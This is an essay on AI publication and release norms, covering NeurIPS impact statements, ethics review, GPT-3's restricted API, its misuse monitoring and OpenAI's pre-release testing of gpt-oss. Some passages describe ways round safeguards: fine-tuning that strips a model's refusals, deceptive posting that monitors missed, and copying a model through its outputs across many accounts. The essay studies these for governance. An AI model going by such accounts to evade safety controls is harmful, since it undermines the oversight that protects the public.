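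For misuse, Hall and colleagues suggested a different parallel with encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Criminals use both, but security researchers have overwhelmingly supported developing them because the same functions protect journalists and dissidents. Hall and colleagues acknowledged that the parallel was limited and that the right answer would depend on context. They also noted that responsible disclosure is harder in AI, where it may be unclear whom to warn. If a model reveals private text that it memorised during training, those affected could include its developer, the owner of the text and the people mentioned in it. Others had proposed biosecurity as a better comparison for AI, mainly because weaknesses in both fields are hard to fix.

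The claim that publication leads to defences also depends on what researchers choose to publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Only eight took any of three protective steps: reporting vulnerabilities to those affected, restricting access to the tool, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Half of the papers released code or prompts. Four of these 27 took a protective step, as did four of the 27 that released neither. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that researchers who shared their tools did more to help defenders.

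Researchers who study attacks on language systems generally say they publish to raise awareness. Yet *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of the peer-reviewed papers it examined came without usable code. Defenders would first have to rebuild those attacks, and criminals might exploit them in the meantime. This supports the critics of secrecy, at least for attacks that defenders know how to stop.

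Academic incentives also favour attacks. A researcher can demonstrate an attack with one striking failure, but someone proposing a defence must argue that it withstands every attack tried so far, and a later paper may refute it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that this is why defence papers seem harder to publish. Zellers had wanted norms to discourage researchers from releasing attacks without accompanying defences.

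### What the two sides disagreed about

Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that most people in the debate valued both openness and caution, and that they disagreed largely about facts. People disagree about the size of the risks, and some worry most about misuse while others worry about a few rich laboratories and countries gaining control of AI. People also disagree about whether restrictions work, given that a different group may release the same thing, and about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. If they are, laboratories have reason to practise restraint early, even with a model that needs little of it.

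This explains some of the confusion over GPT-2. Critics showed that the model was fairly harmless, or easy to copy, but this did not answer people who mainly wanted to establish a habit. Connor Leahy, for example, had held back only to support that habit.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also described a conflict that the comparison with software flaws can hide. A vendor can learn about a flaw in private, but changing a social system usually takes publicity, which can also alert people who would misuse the technology. Telephone companies may not stop callers from faking their numbers until the public is alarmed about cloned voices, but swindlers can learn from the same publicity that voice cloning works. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this risk an attention hazard. They also compared growing access to a ratchet, because it is generally irreversible. A laboratory can release a withheld model later,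 but it cannot take back weights it has already released.

Beliefs about whether restrictions work are the easiest of these to test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which builds on Shevlane and Dafoe's work, argues for measuring the delay separately for each actor. Suppose that withholding a flaw-finding model delays a criminal gang and a hospital's security team by eight months, but a hostile government by only two weeks. The hospital gains time against the gang, but the government gets the tool more than seven months before the hospital does. The laboratory could close that gap by giving the hospital early access while still withholding the model from the gang.

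## Risk statements and ethics review at AI conferences

OpenAI's staged release covered one family of models, but a rule at a major conference could affect thousands of papers, because researchers need conference publications for jobs and promotions. In 2020, the NeurIPS organisers began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to describe its possible good and bad effects on society, and they began sending some papers to ethics reviewers.

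The new rule resembled the pre-publication risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues had discussed, but it was broader, applying to every paper, including those outside sensitive areas such as computer security. It was also weaker, because it did not require authors to reconsider what they released.

### The proposal to change peer review

The idea for the statements came from Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted online on 29 March 2018, five weeks after the malicious-use report. They complained that computer scientists described only the benefits of their inventions, like doctors writing about a treatment but ignoring its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require papers and grant proposals to discuss all reasonable impacts, including negative ones, and to support the discussion with evidence.

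To decide what was "reasonable", they suggested starting with harms that had received significant press coverage. This would work for familiar problems, such as job losses from automation, but less well for a new method of attack, which journalists are unlikely to have written about before the paper comes out.

If a paper's authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good, even after future research and policy had reduced the harm, Hecht and colleagues still wanted the conference to publish it. They wanted employers to consider a researcher's choice of projects when hiring and promoting instead. They also wanted reviewers to be stricter with grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that is likely to hurt them. The proposal does not discuss withholding code or model weights.

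Hecht and colleagues' idea resembles the malicious-use report, and both groups were worried about deepfakes. But Hecht and colleagues do not cite the report, and they traced their idea to discussions that began at a meeting in June 2017. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2018 report, later worked with Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues on *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, an unofficial guide for authors, and helped write an early study of the new rule.

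### How the 2020 rule worked

One of the 2020 organisers, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, told him that a colleague had passed the proposal to the people in charge of the programme and that it "made a lot of sense to us". The ethics reviews, by contrast, grew out of researchers' complaints on Twitter about several papers at the 2019 conference, including one that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice and another that predicted whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. Shevlane thought the critics mainly objected to doubtful assumptions in these papers, which is a separate concern from criminal use.

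Authors put their statement in a separate section that did not count towards the page limit. Those doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper only because its statement was poor. The call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, did allow them to reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality.

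Ethics reviewers saw a paper only if a technical reviewer or senior committee member had flagged it and it was otherwise likely to be accepted. Thirteen papers met those conditions. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog about computer science theory, quotes the organisers as saying that they rejected four of these and accepted seven conditionally. Some authors had to discuss the risks more clearly, and others had to remove problematic datasets. About 1,900 papers appeared at the conference that year.

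The organisers deliberately gave authors little guidance about what to write. Taylor expected the first year's statements to serve as precedents for later ones.

### What the authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Around 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 2% for applied ones.

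OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The paper's many authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the malicious-use report. The statement discussed misuse in detail, along with fairness and energy use, and some of the authors had worked mainly on this analysis.

Most other authors paid less attention to misuse. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "malicious" 113 times across all the statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy" and 641 for "bias" and "biases". At most 6% of the statements therefore contained "malicious". This is a rough guide, since some authors may have described misuse in other words. The statements also contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". Ashurst and colleagues called that count a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without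 using any such word.

Nanayakkara and colleagues studied a sample of 300 statements more closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the study, 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Some authors left out negative effects or wrote that there were none.

In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, nearly half of the authors finished their statement within an hour, and the great majority took under two hours. Some felt unqualified, and one said they would be writing novels if they liked writing fiction. Others said the requirement had made them think about the effects of their work, and 16% had sought outside help.

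Authors also had reasons to keep their statements bland. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal pointed out that authors don't want to annoy the reviewers who decide whether their paper is accepted, and thought this was why people chose uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Several people told Shevlane they were concerned that company lawyers and publicity staff would check the statements, because a journalist could easily turn an admission of risk into a headline. These pressures probably affect statements about misuse more than most, since an author who explains clearly how a criminal could use a method gives reviewers a reason to object to it.

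### From statements to a checklist

In 2021, new organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which also covered topics such as reproducibility. Authors had to say whether they had discussed their work's potential negative effects on society. The guidance gave disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of malicious or unintended uses, and also mentioned security problems such as attacks on machine learning systems.

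The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers now asked only about negative effects, which removed an opportunity for authors to advertise the benefits of their work. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit, and authors could also use the one extra page they received for more results. Ashurst and colleagues noted that the discussions would be harder to study because they could appear anywhere in the paper.

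The ethics reviews expanded at the same time. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, and that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. This time the organisers sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers whether or not they were likely to be accepted. They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with the ethical problems, and all eight teams did so. They rejected one paper from the main programme because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time, compared with nearly 7,000 rejected for academic reasons.

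One common problem, familiar from computer security, was that some researchers had found ways to attack AI systems in public use but had not properly told the affected organisations before publishing. Security conferences such as NDSS already required authors to plan for such disclosure. Ethics reviewers sometimes also recommended limits on distributing data or code, the closest the process came to the 2018 report's idea of choosing a degree of openness for each result.

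Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. As an experiment, the organisers gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Among papers that received two ethics reviews, the ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether there was an ethical problem in 26% of cases, and both found none in about 35%.

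These figures cover every kind of ethical problem, including plagiarism, which technical reviewers flagged by mistake. Papers with an obvious criminal use might be easier to spot, but if they are not, a conference that relies on its ordinary reviewers will miss much of the dangerous work. Bengio and colleagues recommended more training for reviewers and automatic searches for papers on sensitive subjects. They had run such searches late in the process and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

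Other conferences adopted similar measures. In 2021, reviewers at NAACL, a language processing conference, sent 143 of the 1,797 main-programme submissions (8%) to an ethics committee. By 2022, ICML, another leading machine learning conference, required authors to point out and address any risks of their work, according to Shevlane.

NeurIPS gave its ethics reviews a more formal basis in 2023 by publishing a Code of Ethics and updating its reviewer instructions to match. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 474 papers, or 4.37%, in 2022. A flag means only that a reviewer had a concern, so these figures do not measure how many papers were dangerous.

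### What changed in the papers

Shevlane studied the ethics reviews of 14 papers and concluded that the process mainly governed how researchers wrote about risk. One of his examples is a 2021 paper on identifying chess players from their style of play, which implied that similar methods could identify people by other habits, such as how they write. The organisers accepted the paper on condition that it discuss this danger more fully. The researchers satisfied them by adding a section which argued that chess was a harmless setting in which to learn about the risks before somebody developed the technique for a more sensitive one.

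Another paper described a way to steer the text that models such as GPT-2 produce. The ethics reviewers objected to the authors' optimism about using AI to fight misleading content. One reviewer supplied a more cautious description of the problem, the authors copied part of it into their paper, and the organisers accepted the paper. The reviewers did not ask who would benefit from better steering, although poor steering had been one reason to doubt GPT-2's value to propagandists.

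A warning in a paper may still do some good. After reading a paper about reconstructing medical scans, an ethics reviewer worried that hospitals might use the method too soon, and the organisers asked the authors to add a caution. A conscientious engineer might heed it, but a fraudster would ignore such a warning. Researchers who publish a method usually do not know who is using it and cannot make them stop.

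Shevlane thought that reviewing papers one at a time was part of the problem. Most NeurIPS papers make a small improvement to general methods, and their effects depend on what other people later combine them with. One submission to ICLR, another machine learning conference, included a warning that very advanced AI might escape human control. A reviewer asked the authors to address the specific implications of their own paper, which was a reasonable request for a single paper. They deleted the warning, the only large risk they had raised, and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

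Rejection is also a drastic measure, so organisers seldom use it. Authors would soon stop submitting to a conference that rejected its most important papers. Some researchers who worry about powerful AI think the papers that advance it most are often the most dangerous, and these papers also win prizes. NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a best paper award in 2020, although OpenAI itself was worried about misuse of the model.

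### Reviewing finished work

Conference reviewers see a project only when it is finished, by which point the researchers have already built the system and need the publication. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), by Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, compares NeurIPS with university ethics boards and funding bodies, which consider research before it begins, while the researchers can still change the plan.

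Researchers have often put a paper online by the time a conference reviews it, a practice that was already common in machine learning by 2017. Conferences generally tolerate this, so rejecting a paper on ethical grounds may deny the researchers credit without restricting access to their work. Some readers may take a rejected paper less seriously, but that does little to prevent misuse if the method works.

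Shevlane contrasted this with an attempt by physicists to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. In 1939, Leo Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University agreed to send new papers to the journal *Physical Review*, which would delay publication but record when each paper arrived, so that it could later be settled who had made a discovery first. The 2018 report described a hypothetical coordinating body for AI that would protect researchers' credit in much the same way. The physicists' scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. It required every group that made the discovery to stay silent, and it required the journal to receive papers before the public did. AI conferences often cannot count on receiving papers before the public does.

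Reviewing research earlier does not necessarily improve the review. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscience grant applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none considered future effects on society. Applicants said that they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Those who considered larger effects had involved specialists from other fields. The House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal for AI funding applications could easily have had the same problem.

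### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In May 2021, the non-profit Partnership on AI, whose questions Salesforce had used before releasing CTRL, published its own advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The document cites the malicious-use report as a fuller discussion of malicious uses and thanks two of the report's authors, Miles Brundage and Haydn Belfield, for their feedback.

The white paper recommends that researchers disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. It also recommends that lab heads arrange reviews while ideas are at an early stage, and praise people who point out risks. Under its recommendations, conferences and journals would judge how well authors have considered the consequences of their work, and set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

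The Partnership also recommended that researchers report how much computing they used, partly to help others estimate which attackers could afford to build something similar. The GPT-2 debate had shown how important that estimate is. To avoid repetitive statements, researchers reporting a small improvement could cite an existing discussion of the risks and briefly describe what their own work adds. A major advance would call for a longer analysis. The Partnership recognised that some researchers might then play down their contribution to avoid writing one.

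The Partnership on AI wanted ordinary reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of a paper's risks, and a separate panel from several disciplines to judge the danger using other information as well. The case for this separation is persuasive, because authors will learn to leave out serious dangers if reviewers use the dangers they list to decide whether to reject the paper. For a risky paper, the panel could consider removing some details, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. It might also remove part of the paper's discussion of misuse, which could serve as instructions for an attacker.

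These measures are much closer to the 2018 report's proposals than the NeurIPS statements were. The Partnership expected them to be rare, and wrote that the responsible course for most research was to publish it as widely as possible. But it could not make conferences adopt them, and a panel could restrict little once researchers had posted their code. Early review within laboratories could avoid that problem, though outsiders might never learn how it worked. The Partnership noted that companies rarely published details of their internal reviews, so it was often unclear whether they considered effects on society at all.

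The Partnership also suggested looking into risk categories for AI research, like the safety levels biologists use for laboratories. Work might need closer attention if it made some activity possible on a much larger scale or allowed a machine to impersonate people. Automated spear phishing, the malicious-use report's main example, would involve both.

### The case for building a habit

Defenders of statements and ethics reviews usually argue that they teach researchers to think about consequences. The Partnership compared this to exercising a muscle. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the reviews were "meant to be educational, not prohibitive". On this view, it matters less that a review comes too late for one paper, because its authors may think about misuse sooner when they choose their next project.

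Some evidence suggests that researchers engaged with the process. In 2020, three-quarters of researchers with theoretical papers wrote a statement even though the organisers had told them they could opt out. In 2021, authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews, and some said the feedback had helped them. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that a generation of researchers might choose their projects differently as a result, but warned that people could start treating ethics as a formality.

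Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Shevlane measured whether authors later chose safer projects or released less of their work. A study could test this by comparing authors who had been through an ethics review with similar authors whose papers nobody had flagged. The comparison would be fairer than it might seem, because the 882 papers that went to two committees in 2021 show that chance played a large part in who was flagged.

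## GPT-3 and access through a provider

OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, but in June 2020 it decided to keep those of its successor, GPT-3, private. Customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. Brundage and colleagues had called this arrangement central access licensing and asked whether it could serve as a security measure.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could take on a new task from a short written description. For example, a user could type an instruction to translate English into French, give "sea otter" and its translation as an example, and add "cheese", hoping GPT-3 would continue with "fromage". Developers usually had to train earlier models further for each task, and they wanted their own copy to do it. With GPT-3, typing into a text box was often enough, so OpenAI could sell access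 to the model without handing over a copy.

### How the interface worked

OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through a web page where people could type in text and an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' programs send text to the model and use the results. At first, people had to apply for access and wait. OpenAI (2020) also required developers to pass a review before launching a product. Its staff asked who would use the product, how open-ended it was, and how the developer planned to handle misuse.

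The reviewers were wary of any product that let users generate large amounts of any text they liked, since those users would in effect have GPT-3 without OpenAI's controls. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was easier to approve. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) showed how a developer might build one. The program would put a few sample questions and answers before each user's question. One sample would be a question about a presidential election, answered with a refusal. GPT-3 would then tend to respond with a refusal to other questions unrelated to mathematics.

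After a developer launched a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI's staff sometimes got test accounts from the developer and tried to misuse the product. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far more than people could read, so OpenAI built programs to flag suspicious text, including one that looked for political content.

Most of these controls correspond to something in the 2018 report.

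| Idea in the 2018 report | OpenAI's version for GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Users do not receive the code or weights | The model ran only on computers that OpenAI controlled |
| Terms of use forbid malicious use | OpenAI banned spam, harassment and deception, among other things, and closed accounts that broke the rules |
| Limits on speed hinder large-scale attacks | Each account had rate limits and a quota |
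| Prices make mass attacks unprofitable | Customers paid by the amount of text, about $1 for 10,000 words in early 2022 |
| The provider tries to recognise misuse | Automatic filters and staff checked how people used the model |
| Caps on queries slow down copying | Customers had to apply for a higher quota |

OpenAI's review of each product before launch went further than anything in the report's account of central access. Pricing was probably the weakest defence, and OpenAI did not present it as one in its launch announcement. At the 2022 price, a million phishing emails of 100 words each would have cost about $10,000. That might have made crude spam unprofitable, but a single targeted message of the same length would have cost only about a cent.

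### Safety and revenue

Companies were already selling image recognition through similar interfaces before 2018, as the report noted, so OpenAI could have chosen this arrangement without any thought of misuse. OpenAI gave three reasons for it. Two would apply equally well to a harmless model: sales would help pay for research, including safety research, and the models were so large that few other organisations could afford to run them. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing people's access, which it could not do once it had published the weights.

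The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. The OpenAI employees Shevlane interviewed described both motives. Cameron, the senior employee who had tested GPT-2 in an airport, said that the API began in about January 2020 as an internal tool, because staff learned more about the models when more people at the company tried them. Colleagues soon realised that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron thought that showing OpenAI could make money would help that relationship. Another employee, called Robin in Shevlane's account, saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

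These motives are hard to separate, because a company has to control access to a model both to charge for it and to prevent misuse. The best evidence of a real safety motive is that some of the rules cost OpenAI business. It refused to approve political products and discouraged general-purpose chatbots, though in 2022 it launched a very successful one itself, ChatGPT. Even these rules could partly reflect a young company's fear of scandal.

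The commercial launch also worked against another safety aim, which was to avoid drawing attention to progress towards more general AI. Partly for that reason, OpenAI's researchers had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull. But the API needed customers, and in July 2020 early users posted demonstrations online that made GPT-3 famous.

Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2018 report and were all at OpenAI, are the main documented link between the report and the API. OpenAI's announcement of the API does not cite the report. Brundage was the first author of OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which traces the company's research on misuse to its 2018 work on the malicious use of AI. OpenAI therefore saw the API as part of the same effort, but nothing shows that the report's passage on central access led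 to the API.

### How central access became normal

Brundage and colleagues had asked how central access could last once other groups could build something equally good. Other developers had undercut the staged release of GPT-2 within four to seven months. Shevlane found that by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open version of the same size. BigScience, an international project organised by Hugging Face, released one that July.

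The difference was mostly the cost of computing. Connor Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, now wanted an open GPT-3 so that researchers could study how it worked. His group, EleutherAI, found that Google's free computing was no longer enough. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, offered to buy the necessary chips if the group would test them, but a global shortage delayed delivery. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last a year at best, but the model EleutherAI released in February 2022 was still about one-ninth the size of GPT-3.

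OpenAI's approach could work even if other companies had similar models, provided that they also restricted access. Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs both sold access to similar models under similar rules. In several places AI21's terms of use linked the company's own name to OpenAI's Charter, apparently by mistake, which suggests that its staff had followed OpenAI's example closely. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022), the three companies jointly recommended rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of products before launch. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support. By then, companies usually sold leading language models by providing access through a central service, although some developers continued to publish weights.

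As the arrangement spread, OpenAI relaxed some of its controls. It ended the waiting list in November 2021, saying it was more confident that it could detect misuse, and in March 2023 it stopped reviewing products before launch. *Safety best practices*, a later OpenAI guide for developers, recommends but does not require attaching a coded identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, called the safety requirements for companies that build on such APIs "almost nonexistent". That criticism would have been unfair to OpenAI in 2020, when it reviewed every product, but it is fairer now that OpenAI has dropped the review.

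### What OpenAI caught and what it missed

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but they also found advertisements for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles, but a pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

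This is good evidence for keeping a release adjustable, since OpenAI could change its rules when its forecasts turned out to be wrong. It is also a reason for caution about risk assessments made before publication, because the people who knew GPT-3 best, and had been studying misuse for years, failed to foresee much of what its users would do.

Monitoring worked best when the text itself was objectionable. In April 2021 it emerged that some players of *AI Dungeon*, an adventure game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring had detected this, and the company asked the game's developers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter also blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

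Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that monitoring could miss deceptive uses of GPT-3. In the summer of 2020 he had no access to the model himself, so he asked a doctoral student to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted about one self-help article a day without disclosing that GPT-3 had written almost all of it. One article reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr ended the experiment himself. He told Shevlane that the articles themselves would not have looked wrong to OpenAI, because the deception was in how he presented them.

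OpenAI (2024) gave a more serious example in a submission to the US government. Working with Microsoft, it had cut off several state-linked hacking groups that were using its models, and it argued that it could not have done this if the groups had been able to run the weights on their own computers. That is true, but the submission does not show how much difference losing the models made to hackers who had plenty of other tools.

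### What structured access adds

Shevlane used GPT-3 as an early example of what he called structured access, in which a developer lets people use an AI system while controlling what they can do with it. The developer needs rules about who may use the system and for what. It also needs to control whether users can modify or reproduce the system, because a user who can retrain the model or build a copy can bypass the rules.

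Publication debates had mostly been about which information to release. Shevlane argued that this choice could not separate good uses from bad ones, because the same weights serve both. For example, Microsoft's researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, without the code needed to get text out of it. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. The staged release of GPT-2 had a similar weakness, since the smaller models were worse at everything and not just at writing propaganda, so Shevlane did not count it as structured access.

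Shevlane explained more fully than the 2018 report why a remote service is easier to govern than a published file, and how such services could develop. A provider could let outside researchers retrain a model or examine its workings without giving them a copy. An independent organisation could host models for laboratories that could not afford to run their own service, and decide who may use each one. Shevlane cited the report only for the point that malicious people might rework an AI system, though he thanked two of its authors, Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, for comments.

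Structured access does little to control the spread of ideas. The GPT-3 paper, and related work on how performance improves with size, showed other laboratories that larger models trained on more data would probably keep getting better. Several Chinese groups built similar models. Leahy told Shevlane that almost all of the harm from GPT-3 was done the moment the paper came out. Few people would put it so strongly, but OpenAI's close control over how customers used GPT-3 did not extend to what competitors learned from it.

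### Copying a model through its outputs

Brundage and colleagues had warned that an attacker could reconstruct a model from its answers. OpenAI made this harder by setting quotas and, by default, showing only the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each point. A full list of probabilities would have been more useful for training a copy. Robin thought that nobody except one of OpenAI's largest customers could have copied GPT-3, and that even such a customer would have had to deceive the company on a large scale.

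In 2025 and 2026, leading American laboratories publicly accused foreign competitors of training models on large volumes of output from the laboratories' own models. Research in those years also suggested that a smaller model could gain much of a stronger model's reasoning skill by training on a fairly small set of that model's answers. Outsiders cannot easily check the accusations, which rest largely on account records that only the laboratories hold. The laboratories would also benefit commercially from tighter rules. Whether or not the accusations are accurate, a quota on each account offers little protection against someone who opens thousands of accounts.

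A copy made this way usually imitates the original well on some tasks and less well on others. The security risk depends mainly on whether the copy acquires the original's dangerous abilities.

### What researchers lost

The 2018 report acknowledged that central access would keep a technology from well-intentioned researchers as well as from criminals. At first, GPT-3 seemed likely to confirm this. In September 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and had admitted very few. Its first partners included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where Rowan Zellers's team had built Grover.

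Access soon became much wider than it had been for GPT-2. Researchers used the API to test GPT-3's mathematics, measure how often it repeated common falsehoods, and show that it associated Muslims with violence. Users also got much better code out of GPT-3 than OpenAI's staff had. The API made such research easier, because few universities could have run a model of that size even if OpenAI had given them the weights.

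Shevlane identified five things that researchers still could not do properly:

- run as many experiments as they liked, because of quotas;
- look at the weights, or at the activity inside the model as it processed a text;
- change individual parts of the model to see what they did;
- search the training data, to check whether an impressive answer was simply copied from the web;
- compare versions of the model from different stages of its training.

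Some of these limits protected GPT-3 from being copied, and others mainly saved money. For a couple of weeks, one university group with free access used as much computing as OpenAI's third-largest customer, and staff had to ask it to cut back. Robin argued that the ban on looking inside the model mattered less than it seemed, since researchers did not yet understand even the much smaller models that anyone could download. Leahy disagreed, saying that nearly everything interesting about GPT-3 happened in its inner layers, before it produced any text.

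OpenAI could have closed some of these gaps without releasing anything dangerous, for example by letting researchers search the training data through a web page. Shevlane was also disappointed that OpenAI published no breakdown of what customers used GPT-3 for. Only OpenAI had the complete records, so outsiders had to guess from the model's abilities how it was affecting society.

### Power in the hands of a few companies

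Some participants at the 2017 Oxford workshop thought concentrated power was the greatest danger from AI. The GPT-3 interface let a single company, OpenAI, decide which products could be built on the model and who could use them. In March 2022, for instance, people in 152 countries could sign up, but those in China and Russia could not. OpenAI had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor, for use in Microsoft's own products.

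Shevlane doubted that publishing weights would spread power as widely as its supporters assumed. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it. Many AI systems are also most useful to people who are already powerful. For example, an employee who can download the software an employer uses to monitor staff still can't install it to monitor the boss.

He preferred to have governments or independent bodies set the rules that providers enforce. A regulator that wanted to ban a harmful use could check a few large providers much more easily than thousands of people running their own copies. Cameron agreed that small companies should not make these decisions, but said that OpenAI had to make them while there was no decent regulation.

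This is a reasonable case for regulating providers, but it does not justify their power in the meantime. Until a government acts, customers depend on a company's judgement and have little way to challenge it. Structured access also makes it easier for a government to misuse its influence over who gets a model. This risk became more urgent when access to some of the strongest systems began to depend on official approval.

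The cost of training contributed to the concentration, along with the interface. Training a model like GPT-3 cost on the order of $10 million, which a university could hardly justify spending on a single paper. Large companies' share of papers at leading AI conferences had already risen from about 10% in 2000 to about 30% in 2019. Competition from other providers and from models with published weights has since given customers more choice.

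### Safety as a reason for commercial secrecy

Brundage and colleagues had warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and described its design and training, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, gave no details of the new model's size, design, hardware, training data or training methods. OpenAI attributed the omissions to both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

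Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. OpenAI promised to give further details to some outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

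OpenAI did not hide its commercial motive, but it did not explain which of the details it withheld about GPT-4 were dangerous, or to whom, as the 2018 report's rule about giving reasons in public would seem to require. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 had might well have helped a rival laboratory, but not a fraudster who could never afford to train it. OpenAI could reply that helping rivals is a safety problem if it makes them rush to build more powerful systems. That argument can be sincere, but it would justify keeping almost any useful discovery secret, and it goes well beyond the malicious uses that the 2018 report was about.

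Google DeepMind's restrictions were more plainly commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months. Former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release work that competitors could use, or that made its Gemini models look bad.

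A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the new rules would spare researchers from spending time on papers that would not win approval, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to OpenAI. But the person close to DeepMind said that it did not block papers about security flaws, and published them under a policy of responsible disclosure.

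The researchers were unnamed and the papers remained private, so readers could not tell who was right. The Partnership on AI had recommended early review inside laboratories to catch dangerous research, but a manager can use the same review to protect a product. An outside panel that could read the withheld papers in confidence might be able to tell which purpose a review had served, but neither company had announced a panel with the power to overrule its decisions.

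## Testing gpt-oss before releasing its weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. For the previous five years, outsiders could use its new language models only through an interface. Gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single high-end chip, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

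Before the release, OpenAI's staff tried to find out how much harm people could do with the larger model if anyone could download it, and the company used the results in deciding whether to release the weights. This is what Brundage and colleagues meant by pre-publication risk assessment, but the link to their report is only a resemblance. Neither the paper on the test nor OpenAI's official description of the model cites the 2018 report, and none of the report's 26 authors helped write them.

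### How the test worked

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by sending the finished model harmful requests and counting how often it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that these refusals don't show how dangerous the model could become, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. The five researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore used what they called malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

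OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. The researchers then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

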